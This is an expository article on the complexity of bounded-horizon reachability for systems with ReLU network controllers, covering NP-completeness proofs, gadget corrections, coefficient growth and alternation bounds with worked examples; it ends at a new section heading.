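# The complexity of bounded-horizon reachability for systems controlled by ReLU networks

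## The problem, its parameters and the complexity classes

Reachability analysis asks which states a system can get to from a given set of start states. Its main use is safety verification, since a system is safe if no trajectory from the permitted start states enters an unsafe set. Engineers now use neural networks as controllers, partly because a trained network needs little computation while the machine is running, and this has made reachability analysis both more pressing and more difficult. In *Reach-SDP*, for example, Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) trained a network to approximate a quadrotor controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. They then had to establish that the quadrotor would still reach its goal and respect its constraints.

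Many of these networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons form layers, each layer takes the outputs of the one before it, and the last layer omits the cut-off at zero. Such a network computes a continuous, piecewise affine function. The input space divides into polyhedral pieces, and on each piece the function is a linear map plus a constant.

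### The feedback loop

A *ReLU feedback loop* is a system that moves in discrete steps according to

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B f(x(t)) + c.

The state x(t) is a list of d real numbers, f is the function that the ReLU network computes, and f(x(t)) is the control input. The matrices A and B and the vector c describe the plant, which is the machine under control. All entries and network weights are rational, so the loop has an exact finite description. Hu and colleagues use the same equation, but they let A, B and c change over time, and they clip the control input to the actuators' limits. The definition still covers clipping, because two more ReLU layers can perform it. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, allow any function as the plant, but their hardness proof needs only a very simple affine one.

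The remaining parts of an instance are two polyhedra, the start set and the target set. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. *k-step reachability* is the problem of deciding whether some state x(0) in the start set leads to a state x(t) in the target set for some t between 0 and k, where k is the *horizon*.

A loop with one state variable and one neuron serves as an example. The plant doubles its state at every step and adds the control input, so x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), and the network outputs u(t) = −4 max(0, x(t) − 1/2). The control input is zero while x is at most 1/2 and negative above that. From x(0) = 0.2, the state doubles to 0.4 and then to 0.8, because the neuron is off at both steps. At 0.8 the neuron outputs 0.3, so the control input is −1.2 and the state falls to 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. If the target is x ≥ 3/4, this trajectory is in the target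 at step 2 and out of it at step 3.

The *activation pattern* of a trajectory is the record of which neurons are on and off at each step. For the trajectory from 0.2, it is off, off, on. Suppose the start set is the interval from 0 to 1/4. Start states up to 1/8 have the pattern off, off, off, and three steps take x to 8x. Start states above 1/8 have the pattern off, off, on, and three steps take x to 2 − 8x. Each of these two intervals is a *linear region*, a set of start states with one activation pattern and therefore one affine map over the whole horizon. On the interval from 0 to 1, the same neuron produces two linear regions after one step, four after two and eight after three.

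The start states from 3/16 to 1/4 reach the target at step 2, and those from 3/32 to 5/32 reach it at step 3. No others reach it within three steps. So even in one dimension, with one neuron, the successful start states form two separate intervals, and no single system of linear inequalities describes them.

### Variants of the question

With a *point start*, the start set is a single state. The loop is deterministic, so an algorithm can compute the only trajectory and check each state against the target. The difficulty is that the horizon may be very long or the exact fractions may acquire very many digits. With a *region start*, the start set is a polyhedron, generally containing infinitely many states, and the algorithm has to find a successful one or rule all of them out. In *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) place the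 two cases in different complexity classes for continuous piecewise affine maps, the kind of map that one step of a ReLU feedback loop computes.

The problem also depends on whether the trajectory must be in the target exactly at step k or at some step up to k. Both versions occur in practice. Hu and colleagues' specification requires the system to be in a goal set at the final step and outside certain forbidden sets at every step on the way. In the example above, the choice changes the answer, because the loop starting from 0.2 reaches x ≥ 3/4 within three steps but is not there at step 3.

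One extra state variable turns the "within k steps" question into an "exactly at a step" question. Write the target as a list of inequalities gᵢ·x ≤ hᵢ, and define the violation v(x) as the sum of the terms max(0, gᵢ·x − hᵢ). It is zero if x is in the target and positive otherwise. The new variable m holds the smallest violation so far. It starts at m(0) = 1 and follows the rule

m(t+1) = min(m(t), v(x(t))) = m(t) − max(0, m(t) − v(x(t))).

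The right-hand side uses only ReLUs and sums, so the enlarged system is again a ReLU feedback loop. Since m(t+1) accounts for the trajectory only up to x(t), the original trajectory visits the target within k steps if and only if m(k+1) = 0. For the trajectory from 0.2, where the violation is max(0, 3/4 − x), the values are as follows.

| Step t | State x(t) | Neuron | Violation v(x(t)) | Smallest violation so far m(t) |
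|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | off | 0.55 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | off | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.8 | on | 0 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.4 | off | 0.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | on | 0 | 0 |

This conversion adds one state variable, one neuron for each inequality of the target, a few more neurons to form the minimum and carry values between layers, and a second hidden layer if the network had only one. The reverse conversion needs no extra neurons. It adds a clock variable that starts at 0 and grows by 1 at each step, and it adds "clock = k" to the target's inequalities to exclude every earlier arrival. The two questions are therefore equally hard for most purposes, except in theorems about a fixed, small state dimension, where one additional variable can matter.

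Safety is the complement of reachability, so a loop is safe over k steps if the answer to k-step reachability, with the unsafe set as target, is no. If the unsafe set consists of several polyhedra, the verifier solves the problem once for each. Bazille and colleagues also treat a stricter requirement, that *every* start state reach the target in time. The example fails this requirement because the start state 0 stays at 0 forever. The variable m covers this case too, because m is positive at step k+1 if the start state has missed the target at every step. The requirement therefore fails if and only if some start state leads to m > 0 at step k+1.

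### Why the horizon needs a bound

Without a bound on k the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly on every instance. Schilling and Zimmermann proved this for a trivial plant, whose next state is the control input, with integer weights, six hidden layers, three state variables and a single start state. Their loop simulates a two-counter machine, a computer whose instructions can only increase a counter, decrease it, or jump to another line if it is zero. One state variable holds the line number and the other two hold the counters. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction, and the loop reaches the target exactly when the program halts, which is undecidable.

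The difficulty comes from the unlimited running time, not from a search over start states, since this construction has only one. A finite horizon removes this difficulty. Over k steps, a network with N neurons performs kN neuron evaluations, each either on or off, so there are at most 2^(kN) activation patterns. For each pattern and each step, linear inequalities describe the start states that follow the pattern and lead into the target at that step, and linear programming determines whether any exist. This procedure is impractically slow for large kN, but it always ends. Without a bound, one can run it for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which finds a trajectory into the target if there is one and otherwise never stops. Problems with such a one-sided procedure are *semi-decidable*, and Schilling and Zimmermann show that reachability remains semi-decidable for a wider family of plants, those that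 can be described by finite automata reading infinite strings of digits.

### The parameters

Four numbers describe the size of an instance: the horizon k, the *state dimension* d (the number of real variables in the state), the *neuron count* N (the number of ReLU neurons the loop evaluates in one step), and the number L of *hidden layers* (the ReLU layers the signal passes through in one step). The example loop has d = N = L = 1. The product kL is the *unrolled depth*, because writing out k steps one after another produces a single network with kL hidden layers. That network has kN neurons, plus any needed to carry the state forward. Conventions for counting layers differ. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) includes the output layer, so its ℓ-layer network has ℓ − 1 hidden layers.

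One parameter can be reduced by increasing others. Schilling and Zimmermann also prove undecidability for networks with one hidden layer. They place the six hidden layers side by side in one wide layer and store the intermediate results in the state, so that seven steps of the new loop simulate one step of the old. This makes the network shallower but increases the state dimension and the number of steps. A small L or a small d is therefore little evidence that a loop is easy unless one also knows how the other parameters may vary.

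Another parameter is the *bit-size*, the number of binary digits needed to write all the numbers in an instance. Complexity theory measures running time as a function of this length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains why the difference between a number and its length matters. A 60-digit binary numeral is easy to write, but the number it denotes is larger than the age of the universe in seconds.

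The complexity of a bounded-horizon problem can depend on how the horizon k is written. A *unary horizon* is a string of k symbols, and a *binary horizon* has about log₂ k digits. For k = 1,000,000, that is a million symbols against twenty. Simulating the loop step by step takes a million steps in either case, but this number is linear in the length of the unary horizon and exponential in the length of the binary one. The same procedure can therefore be polynomial under one convention and exponential under the other. For ordinary deterministic programs, deciding whether a program halts within t steps is possible in polynomial time if t is in unary and provably impossible in polynomial time if t is in binary. Bazille and colleagues state their bounded-time results only for unary time and leave the binary case open.

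### The complexity classes

Complexity classes group decision problems, which have a yes or no answer, by the resources an algorithm needs to solve them in the worst case. *P* is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. It includes linear programming.

*NP* contains the problems in which every yes-instance has a certificate of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For reachability, a natural candidate is a start state that leads to the target, provided it can be written with polynomially many digits. *coNP* contains the problems in which every no-instance has such a certificate. Safety has this form because one bad trajectory refutes it, while a proof of safety has to cover every start state.

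*PSPACE* contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *EXPTIME* allows running time up to 2 raised to a polynomial in the input length. *NEXPTIME* relates to EXPTIME as NP does to P, so certificates may be exponentially long and checking them may take exponential time. Each of the classes P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME and NEXPTIME contains the ones before it. Most researchers believe that all five differ, but so far the only proven differences are that P is smaller than EXPTIME and NP is smaller than NEXPTIME. An EXPTIME lower bound is therefore stronger than an NP lower bound, since it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproven assumption.

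A polynomial-time reduction from one problem to another is a fast translation of instances that preserves the answer, so a fast algorithm for the second problem would yield one for the first. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Reachability for a single pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete. The original proof lacked a bound on the size of the numbers, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) supplied in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*.

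These classes are defined using only the total length of the input, which is too coarse a measure for an engineer whose system has three state variables and ten thousand neurons. Parameterized complexity studies how the running time depends separately on the input length n and on one chosen quantity p, such as the state dimension. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable*, or in *FPT*, if an algorithm solves it in time g(p) times a polynomial in n, where g may grow arbitrarily fast but the degree of the polynomial does not depend on p. The larger class *XP* also requires the time to be polynomial in n for each fixed p, but allows the degree to rise with p. With p = 10 and n = 1,000, a running time of 2^p · n is about a million steps, while n^p is 10^30. A problem that is NP-hard at a single fixed value of p is not in XP unless P = NP.

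The classes W[1], W[2] and so on, called the W-hierarchy, lie between FPT and XP. Froese and colleagues define them through the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit outputs "true" for some input with exactly p ones. The index is the maximum number of gates with three or more inputs allowed on any path through the circuit. *W[1]-hardness*, the parameterized counterpart of NP-hardness, means that a problem is not in FPT unless FPT = W[1], which few researchers think likely. The usual example of a W[1]-hard problem is finding p nodes in a graph that are all connected to one another. Trying every set of p nodes takes time of order n^p, which puts the problem in XP, and no known algorithm keeps p out of the exponent of n.

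## Unary horizon: why the problem is NP-complete

When the horizon k is written in unary and the start is a region, k-step reachability is NP-complete. It is in NP for every horizon because each yes-instance has a short certificate, and it is NP-hard even for k = 1. Going from one pass through the network to k passes therefore enlarges the search but does not change the complexity class.

### Guessing the pattern and solving for the state

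Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete for a single pass through a ReLU network. They used a successful start state as the certificate but set no limit on its number of digits. Sälzer and Lange point out in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* that without such a limit, the argument does not even give a procedure that eventually finds every yes-instance. They instead guess which neurons are on and use linear programming to find the numbers.

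Applied to a ReLU feedback loop, the certificate consists of an arrival step t, at most k, and one bit for each of the tN neuron evaluations up to that step. Its length is polynomial because the unary horizon takes up k symbols of the input and the network's description takes up at least N. To check the certificate, an algorithm writes a linear program with separate variables for every step:

- The state x(s) has d variables at each step s from 0 to t. Each neuron has two variables per step, one for its weighted sum z and one for its output y.
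- The inequalities of the start set apply to x(0), and those of the target apply to x(t).
- For each neuron, z equals the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus the neuron's constant. If the guessed bit is "on", the program requires z ≥ 0 and y = z. If it is "off", the program requires z ≤ 0 and y = 0.
- The plant equation links each state to the next.

Any solution to the program is a trajectory from the start set to the target with the guessed pattern. Conversely, any successful trajectory solves the program for its own pattern. The algorithm therefore accepts some certificate if and only if the answer is yes. When a neuron has z = 0, both settings are allowed and give the same output, so the program needs no strict inequalities.

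The program has (t+1)d + 2tN variables, and all its coefficients come directly from the instance. It is at most about k times as long as the description of the loop and is solvable in polynomial time. Substituting each step into the next would eliminate the intermediate variables, but it would also multiply the matrices together, and the proof would then need a bound on the number of digits in the products.

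The one-neuron loop x(t+1) = 2x(t) − 4 max(0, x(t) − 1/2), with start states from 0 to 1/4 and target x ≥ 3/4, shows the check at work. For the certificate "t = 3; off, off, on", the constraints are

0 ≤ x(0) ≤ 1/4,  x(1) = 2x(0) ≤ 1/2,  x(2) = 2x(1) ≥ 1/2,  x(3) = 2 − 2x(2) ≥ 3/4.

They hold for every x(0) between 1/8 and 5/32, so the certificate passes. The pattern "on, off, off" fails because it requires x(0) ≥ 1/2, which is outside the start set. Ruling out one pattern does not rule out the others. Without a certificate, an algorithm may need to try all 2^(kN) patterns, and practical solvers differ mainly in how they reduce this search.

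Another proof represents each neuron's state by a 0-1 variable, which turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a problem also in NP. As Sälzer and Lange note, the usual translation needs a finite bound on every neuron's weighted sum, and in general such bounds exist only if the start set is bounded. Guessing the pattern works for unbounded start sets too. It also yields a short start state, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution with polynomially many digits.

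### Why a point start needs no guess

A single starting point determines the whole activation pattern, so we can decide reachability by simulating the trajectory from that point. With a unary horizon, the simulation takes polynomially many arithmetic operations on numbers of polynomial bit length, so point-start reachability is in P.

Bazille and colleagues observe that the point-to-point version for piecewise affine maps is P-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in P, and researchers do not expect parallel computers to speed it up dramatically. Evaluating a ReLU network is also P-complete, even for a single pass, if the network's depth can grow. For inputs 0 and 1, the neuron max(0, x + y − 1) computes "and", and 1 − x computes "not", so a network can evaluate any Boolean circuit gate by gate. Evaluating a circuit on a given input is a standard P-complete problem.

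### Hardness after a single step

The hardness proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃". Each clause has three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. A solution assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause has at least one true literal.

Katz and colleagues translate such a list into a network by writing true as 1 and false as 0. The negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause with literals a, b and c, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if any literal is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The network then adds these values over all clauses, and the target requires the sum to equal the number of clauses.

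The inputs are real numbers, and a polyhedron that contains 0 and 1 also contains everything between them, so the start set cannot restrict a variable to these two values. Katz and colleagues tried to do this inside the network. For a small number ε > 0, they computed max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that only values of x within ε of 0 or 1 pass this test, but Sälzer and Lange show that every x between 0 and 1 does. For example, with ε = 0.1 and x = 1/2, the result is 0. This error breaks the reduction. Setting every variable to 1/2 makes every literal 1/2, so the three literals of any clause add up to 3/2 and the clause counts as true. The network would therefore accept every formula, including those that have no solution.

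The repair uses the expression

max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2),

which is the distance of x from 1/2. For x between 0 and 1, it equals 1/2 only at the two end points. According to Sälzer and Lange, Katz and colleagues corrected the gadget in a different way in a longer version of their article (2021), but that version still lacks the bound on the certificate's length.

With the new gadget, one hidden layer is enough. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Sälzer and Lange construct a network with the single output

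y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − (sum of the literals in clause j)).

If the start set restricts every xᵢ to [0, 1], the first sum is at most n/2, and the second sum can only reduce y. So y equals n/2 if and only if every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause contains a true literal.

This network fits into a ReLU feedback loop with state dimension n. The plant writes y into the first state variable and sets the others to 0. The target is x₁ = n/2. For n ≥ 3, no start state satisfies this condition, because n/2 is greater than 1. The loop can therefore reach the target within one step only if the network outputs y = n/2.

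For the clause "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃" alone, the loop has three state variables and seven neurons. Six neurons measure the distances from 1/2. The seventh computes max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃), which simplifies to max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃). The target is x₁ = 1.5.

| Start state (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Sum of distances from 1/2 | Clause neuron | x₁ after one step | In the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | yes |
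| (1, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (0, 1, 0.9) | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | no |

The state (0, 1, 0) makes all three literals false. The state with every variable at 1/2, on which the original gadget failed, now misses the target by the largest margin in the table.

This construction has k = 1, L = 1, state dimension n and 2n + m neurons. The state dimension and the neuron count both have to grow with the formula. If the number of variables were bounded, one could test all 2^n assignments, and if the number of neurons were bounded, one could test all activation patterns. Bazille and colleagues' proof of NP-hardness in two dimensions shows that a growing horizon can replace a growing state dimension.

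### How simple the network can be

Sälzer and Lange show that verification remains NP-hard under several restrictions to sparse connections or simple weights. For example, it is NP-hard even if every ReLU neuron has only one input with a non-zero weight, provided that other nodes may form sums without applying a ReLU. In a feedback loop, the plant can form those sums. The matrix A adds up the literals of each clause, the target requires each total to be at least 1, and the network only computes the distances from 1/2. Such a controller is a sum of n separate functions of one variable each, so no neuron needs to combine state variables.

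This version does need its start states restricted to values between 0 and 1. The published proof leaves the inputs unrestricted and checks only the sum of their distances from 1/2. The values 1/2 and 3/2 then pass the check together, because their distances, 0 and 1, have the same sum as two distances of 1/2. Restricting the inputs removes this false solution, and the theorem still holds.

Restricting the weights, like restricting the connections, does not avoid NP-hardness. The one-layer construction uses the values −1, 0, 1/2 and 1. Sälzer and Lange also prove NP-hardness for eight-layer networks whose weights and constants come from a set {−c, 0, d}, for any positive rational numbers c and d. If c = d, their proof also works without the zero, but it then needs input conditions that link several variables.

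Sälzer and Lange conclude that practically relevant classes of networks with a polynomial-time test are unlikely to exist. Their theorems support this for classes defined by depth, sparsity or the set of weights, but are much weaker evidence about trained networks. The hard instances encode logical formulas, and a controller trained to balance a pole need not resemble any of them. A particular controller can still be fast to verify even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

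### Safety and the length of proofs

Safety over a unary horizon is the complement of k-step reachability, so it is coNP-complete. The direct proof that a loop is safe has to rule out every activation pattern. Solvers often find much shorter proofs, but unless NP = coNP, no proof system has polynomial-length proofs for all safe loops.

Deciding whether every start state reaches the target within the horizon is also coNP-complete, as Bazille and colleagues prove for continuous piecewise affine maps in two or more dimensions.

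### Plants that are not affine, and rounded arithmetic

The membership proof relies on every step being linear once the pattern is fixed. A piecewise affine plant, such as a vehicle with several gears, satisfies this condition if the certificate also includes the active piece at each step. The proof does not cover a plant that multiplies state variables, because the constraints are then polynomial inequalities. The best known general upper bound for deciding whether such inequalities have a real solution is PSPACE.

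Exact simulation of a nonlinear plant can take more than polynomial time, even from a single start state. Under the rule x(t+1) = x(t)², for example, the start state 1/2 leads to a number with 2^t binary digits after t steps, which is more than a million digits for t = 20. A verifier can approximate a nonlinear plant arbitrarily closely by affine pieces, but its answer then applies to the approximation. For a "safe" verdict to hold for the real plant, the verifier has to include the approximation error as a disturbance.

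Real controllers also round their numbers, whereas the theorem is about a loop that computes with exact rationals. A state near the edge of the target may therefore lie inside it under one kind of arithmetic and outside it under the other. Solvers round too. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower, and they acknowledge that floating-point arithmetic does not guarantee correct answers.

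Allowing a small numerical tolerance for rounding does not remove the NP-hardness, however. Suppose that the target in the one-layer construction accepts every y greater than n/2 − 1 (for n ≥ 4, this still excludes every start state), and that the three variables in each clause are distinct. For an accepted state, the distances of the variables from the nearer of 0 and 1, plus the outputs of the clause neurons, add up to less than 1. Moving every variable to the nearer of 0 and 1 increases each clause neuron's output by at most the total distance moved, so the output stays below 1. Since the output is now a whole number, it must be 0, and the resulting assignment satisfies every clause.

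The problem is also in NP when the arithmetic is rounded. If the loop runs on fixed-length machine numbers, the start state is a short certificate by itself, and the algorithm only has to simulate k steps to check it.

### When an environment also acts

Most controlled systems face influences that the controller does not choose, such as wind, sensor noise or another vehicle. A simple model adds a disturbance w(t) at every step:

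x(t+1) = A x(t) + B f(x(t)) + c + E w(t),

where E is a fixed matrix and w(t) can be any point of a given polyhedron. The loop is unsafe if *some* start state and *some* sequence of disturbances lead to the target. Both choices are existential, so the linear program only needs extra variables for w(0), w(1) and so on. The problem stays in NP, and safety against all disturbances stays in coNP. If the environment instead picks one of finitely many moves, the certificate records the move at each step.

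Disturbances remove the advantage of a point start. In the one-neuron example, a state that starts at 0 stays there if there are no disturbances. If the environment can add up to 1/16 at each step, the state can go through 1/16, 3/16 and 7/16 to 15/16, which is in the target. In general, a disturbance at step 0 can turn a single state into a region, and the 3-SAT construction can then follow at step 1. Point-start reachability with disturbances is therefore NP-complete, even over two steps.

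Memory and additional agents do not change the complexity class either. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) study several neural agents that may remember past observations, in an environment that behaves unpredictably. They state requirements in linear temporal logic, which describes properties of single trajectories, such as "the speed stays below the limit until the vehicle stops". Describing t steps takes at most t+1 times as many variables as describing one step, including the discrete variables that select linear pieces. Hosseini and colleagues conclude from this that properties with a bounded time span are decidable.

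The same count gives a sharper result when combined with a guessed certificate. A certificate that a system violates a bounded property lists the linear pieces along one bad trajectory and, wherever the violated condition contains an "or", the alternative that holds. Sälzer and Lange treat "or" the same way for single networks. Deciding whether a system violates the property is then in NP, as long as the formula's time span is written out step by step.

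A single trajectory is no longer a proof when existential and universal choices alternate. For example, an engineer might want a start state from which the system reaches its goal whatever the disturbances are, and one trajectory covers only one sequence of disturbances. Sälzer and Lange leave open whether conditions with a given number of alternations are complete for the corresponding levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with NP and coNP and adds one alternation at each level.

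With unlimited alternation, the problem is PSPACE-hard. A standard PSPACE-complete problem is to decide the truth of a statement such as "there is an X₁ such that for every X₂ there is an X₃ such that the formula holds". An environment with two possible moves per step can write the values of X₁, X₂ and X₃ into the state one after another. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express the alternation because it has separate operators for what holds after *some* next move and what holds after *every* next move.

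For a memoryless ReLU-controlled agent in a piecewise linear environment with a bounded number of moves per step, the published lower bound for bounded CTL is PSPACE-hardness and the upper bound is coNEXPTIME. Membership in coNEXPTIME means that every no-instance has a certificate of at most exponential length. The upper bound is this high because a certificate that records activation patterns has to cover every branch of the tree of possible futures, and with two moves per step and 50 steps there are about 10^15 branches. The same bounds hold for a bounded fragment of alternating-time temporal logic, whose formulas describe what a group of agents can bring about whatever the other agents do.

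For ReLU feedback loops with finitely many affine moves per step and a unary time span, the upper and lower bounds meet at PSPACE. From a given start state, an algorithm can explore the tree one branch at a time, reusing the same memory. Each inequality that a branch imposes on the start state involves at most k steps and has polynomially many digits. A non-empty polyhedron defined by such inequalities contains a point with polynomially many digits, no matter how many inequalities there are. The algorithm can therefore guess the start state and check it in polynomial memory, and the problem stays in PSPACE despite the guessing. This argument does not cover alternating moves from a continuous range, because a search cannot list them one by one.

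## How large the numbers become over k steps

The membership proof in the previous section gives every state and every neuron its own variable at every step. Bazille and colleagues instead prove membership in NP for piecewise affine maps by multiplying the matrices of successive steps, which expresses the whole trajectory in terms of the start state alone. Their proof depends on the number of digits in these products, which grows only linearly for ReLU feedback loops. If it doubled at every step, the coefficients for 50 steps would have about 10^15 digits, and an algorithm could not write down the linear program in polynomial time. The number of digits does double at every step for some plants that multiply state variables, and the NP argument then fails.

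### Two ways to write the linear program

Consider­ing the one-neuron loop x(t+1) = 2x(t) − 4 max(0, x(t) − 1/2) with a fixed activation pattern, the coefficients in the equations that link the states never exceed 2 in absolute value if each step has its own variable, however long the horizon is. Substituting each equation into the next makes the coefficient of x(0) after k steps either 2^k or −2^k. For example, the pattern off, off, on gives x(3) = 2 − 8x(0).

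The numerators and denominators of fractions grow in the same way. Under the rule x(t+1) = (3/10)x(t), substitution gives x(100) = (3/10)^100 · x(0), and the denominator 10^100 has 333 bits. Writing a separate equation 10x(t+1) = 3x(t) for each step keeps every coefficient to at most four bits.

Keeping the variables does not remove the large numbers. If x(0) = 1, the only solution of those 100 equations has x(100) = 3^100/10^100, so the 333 bits appear in the solution instead of the coefficients. The NP proof still holds, because the polynomial time bound for linear programming already covers the arithmetic on such numbers. It is enough to show that the program itself is short.

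For a loop with three state variables and 50 neurons, 100 steps require 10,303 variables if all are kept, but only three after substitution. The substituted program still has an inequality for each of the 5,000 neuron evaluations, however, and its coefficients become longer from step to step. Its total length can therefore grow quadratically with the number of steps, while the length of the program that keeps all variables grows linearly.

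### Why the number of digits grows linearly

Suppose that one step of the system is a piecewise affine map with p pieces, and that every numerator and denominator in its coefficients has at most s bits. Bazille and colleagues show that the numerators and denominators of the t-step map then have at most

(d+1)² s p t + (t − 1)⌈log₂(d+1)⌉

bits, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The proof has three steps.

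1. **Turn affine maps into matrices.** Add a coordinate that always equals 1. The map x ↦ Mx + b then becomes multiplication by a single matrix with d+1 rows and columns, and t steps become a product of t such matrices.
2. **Use one denominator.** The p matrices have p(d+1)² entries in total, so the product of all their denominators has at most u = (d+1)² s p bits. Rewriting an entry with this common denominator multiplies its numerator by the other denominators, and the result again has at most u bits.
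3. **Multiply by one more matrix.** The denominator gains at most u bits. Each new numerator is a sum of d+1 products. Each product has at most u bits more than an old numerator, and adding d+1 of them contributes at most ⌈log₂(d+1)⌉ further bits.

The first matrix has entries of at most u bits, and t − 1 multiplications follow, which gives the stated bound. (In the published version of the third step, the new matrix has entries of s bits, although the common denominator can require u. The final bound is correct all the same.)

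The number of bits grows linearly in k because each step multiplies the current product by a matrix from a fixed list, which adds a fixed number of bits. A step would double the number of bits only if it multiplied the current product by itself.

The bound is generous. For the rule x(t+1) = (3/10)x(t), we have d = 1, p = 1 and s = 4, since 10 has four binary digits. The formula allows 1,699 bits after 100 steps, against the actual 333. (The lemma assumes d ≥ 2, but the proof also works for d = 1.)

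Because their length grows linearly in t, the numbers stay short only if t is moderate. After 2^20 steps, the denominator in this example has about 3.5 million bits. This matters when the horizon is written in binary, because 2^20 then takes only 21 bits to write.

### Networks with very many pieces

Bazille and colleagues assume that the input lists all the pieces of the map, so the factor p is at most the length of the input. But a neural network describes its pieces only implicitly, and their number can be exponential in the number of neurons.

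A network that computes the distance of each of 50 variables from 1/2 needs 100 neurons and has 2^50 pieces, because each variable can lie on either side of 1/2. The formula above then allows about 6 × 10^18 bits after one step, but the actual coefficients are 0, 1, −1, 1/2 and −1/2.

The factor p appears in the proof only because the proof uses a common denominator for all pieces, but a trajectory visits just one piece per step. One can instead use a common denominator q for the weights and constants of the loop, where q has no more bits than all the denominators in the loop's description combined. With a fixed activation pattern, one step takes at most L + 2 successive matrix multiplications, one for each hidden layer, one for the output layer and one for the plant. After t steps, every coefficient is a whole number divided by q^(t(L+2)). The numerators also gain a bounded number of bits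 at each multiplication, so the length of the coefficients is linear in t for a given network, regardless of how many pieces it has.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) contains the corresponding theorem for general ReLU networks. For any given activation pattern, the coefficients have polynomial length and are computable in polynomial time. The theorem also applies to feedback loops because k steps written out one after another form a single network about k times as large.

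### How many digits a start state needs

Short coefficients do not by themselves guarantee a short solution. The second lemma that Bazille and colleagues use concerns a system of linear inequalities in d variables whose coefficients are whole numbers of at most b bits. If the system has a solution, it has a rational one whose numerators and denominators have at most about

(2d+1)(b + log₂(2d+1))

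bits. (The lemma as printed has (d+1)b in place of (2d+1)b, but its proof yields the larger figure.) The number of inequalities does not appear in the bound.

To derive such a bound, we can write each variable as the difference of two non-negative variables. The solution set, now in 2d dimensions, then has a corner, where 2d of the inequalities hold with equality. By Cramer's rule, the corner's coordinates are quotients of determinants with 2d rows. Each determinant is a sum of (2d)! products of 2d coefficients, so it has at most about 2d(b + log₂(2d)) bits.

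In the one-neuron loop, the pattern off, off, on with the target x ≥ 3/4 leads to the inequalities 8x(0) ≥ 1 and 32x(0) ≤ 5, and some weaker ones. The largest coefficient has six bits. The formula gives a bound of about 23 bits for the solution, while the start state 1/8 needs four bits.

The two bounds show that every yes-instance of k-step reachability has a successful start state with polynomially many digits. This state can serve as a certificate, because the numbers stay short enough for an algorithm to simulate the loop from it in polynomial time. The bound missing from Katz and colleagues' proof therefore also holds for k steps. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) states it for repeated passes through a network that maps the cube [0, 1]^d into itself. The number of digits is polynomial in the dimension, width, depth, number of steps and length of the weights.

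### Plants that multiply state variables

The equations for many physical systems multiply variables together. Air resistance, for instance, grows with the square of speed at ordinary driving speeds. The squaring rule x(t+1) = x(t)² from the previous section is the simplest such plant. Starting from x(0) = 3/10, its state after t steps is (3/10)^(2^t). The table compares the denominator of this state with the denominator under the linear rule x(t+1) = (3/10)x(t), starting from x(0) = 1.

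| Steps t | Linear rule: bits in the denominator | Squaring: bits in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 3,402 |
| 20 | 67 | about 3.5 million |
| 30 | 100 | about 3.6 billion |
| 100 | 333 | about 4 × 10^30 |

Twenty squarings produce the same fraction as 2^20 steps of the linear rule. After 30 squarings, the denominator alone fills almost 450 megabytes.

These digits are often irrelevant to the answer. Repeated squaring quickly brings 3/10 close to zero, so x(30) is clearly below 1/2. The digits matter when a state is extremely close to the edge of the target, and nobody knows a fast way to settle all such cases.

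Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, discuss PosSLP, a problem that isolates this difficulty. A *straight-line program* starts with the number 1, and each instruction adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether the last result is positive. The best known upper bound on its complexity lies in the counting hierarchy, a series of classes based on counting solutions. Schaefer and colleagues describe this bound as probably below PSPACE but far above NP.

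A quadratic plant can execute any straight-line program. It has one state variable for each result, and at every step it recomputes each variable from the ones it depends on. If the program has n instructions, every result is correct after n steps. A clock variable prevents the plant from reaching the target before then, and the target requires the last result to be at least 1, which for an integer means it is positive. Point-start reachability with such a plant is therefore at least as hard as PosSLP, even with a unary horizon. For a ReLU feedback loop with an affine plant, the same question is in P.

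### The existential theory of the reals

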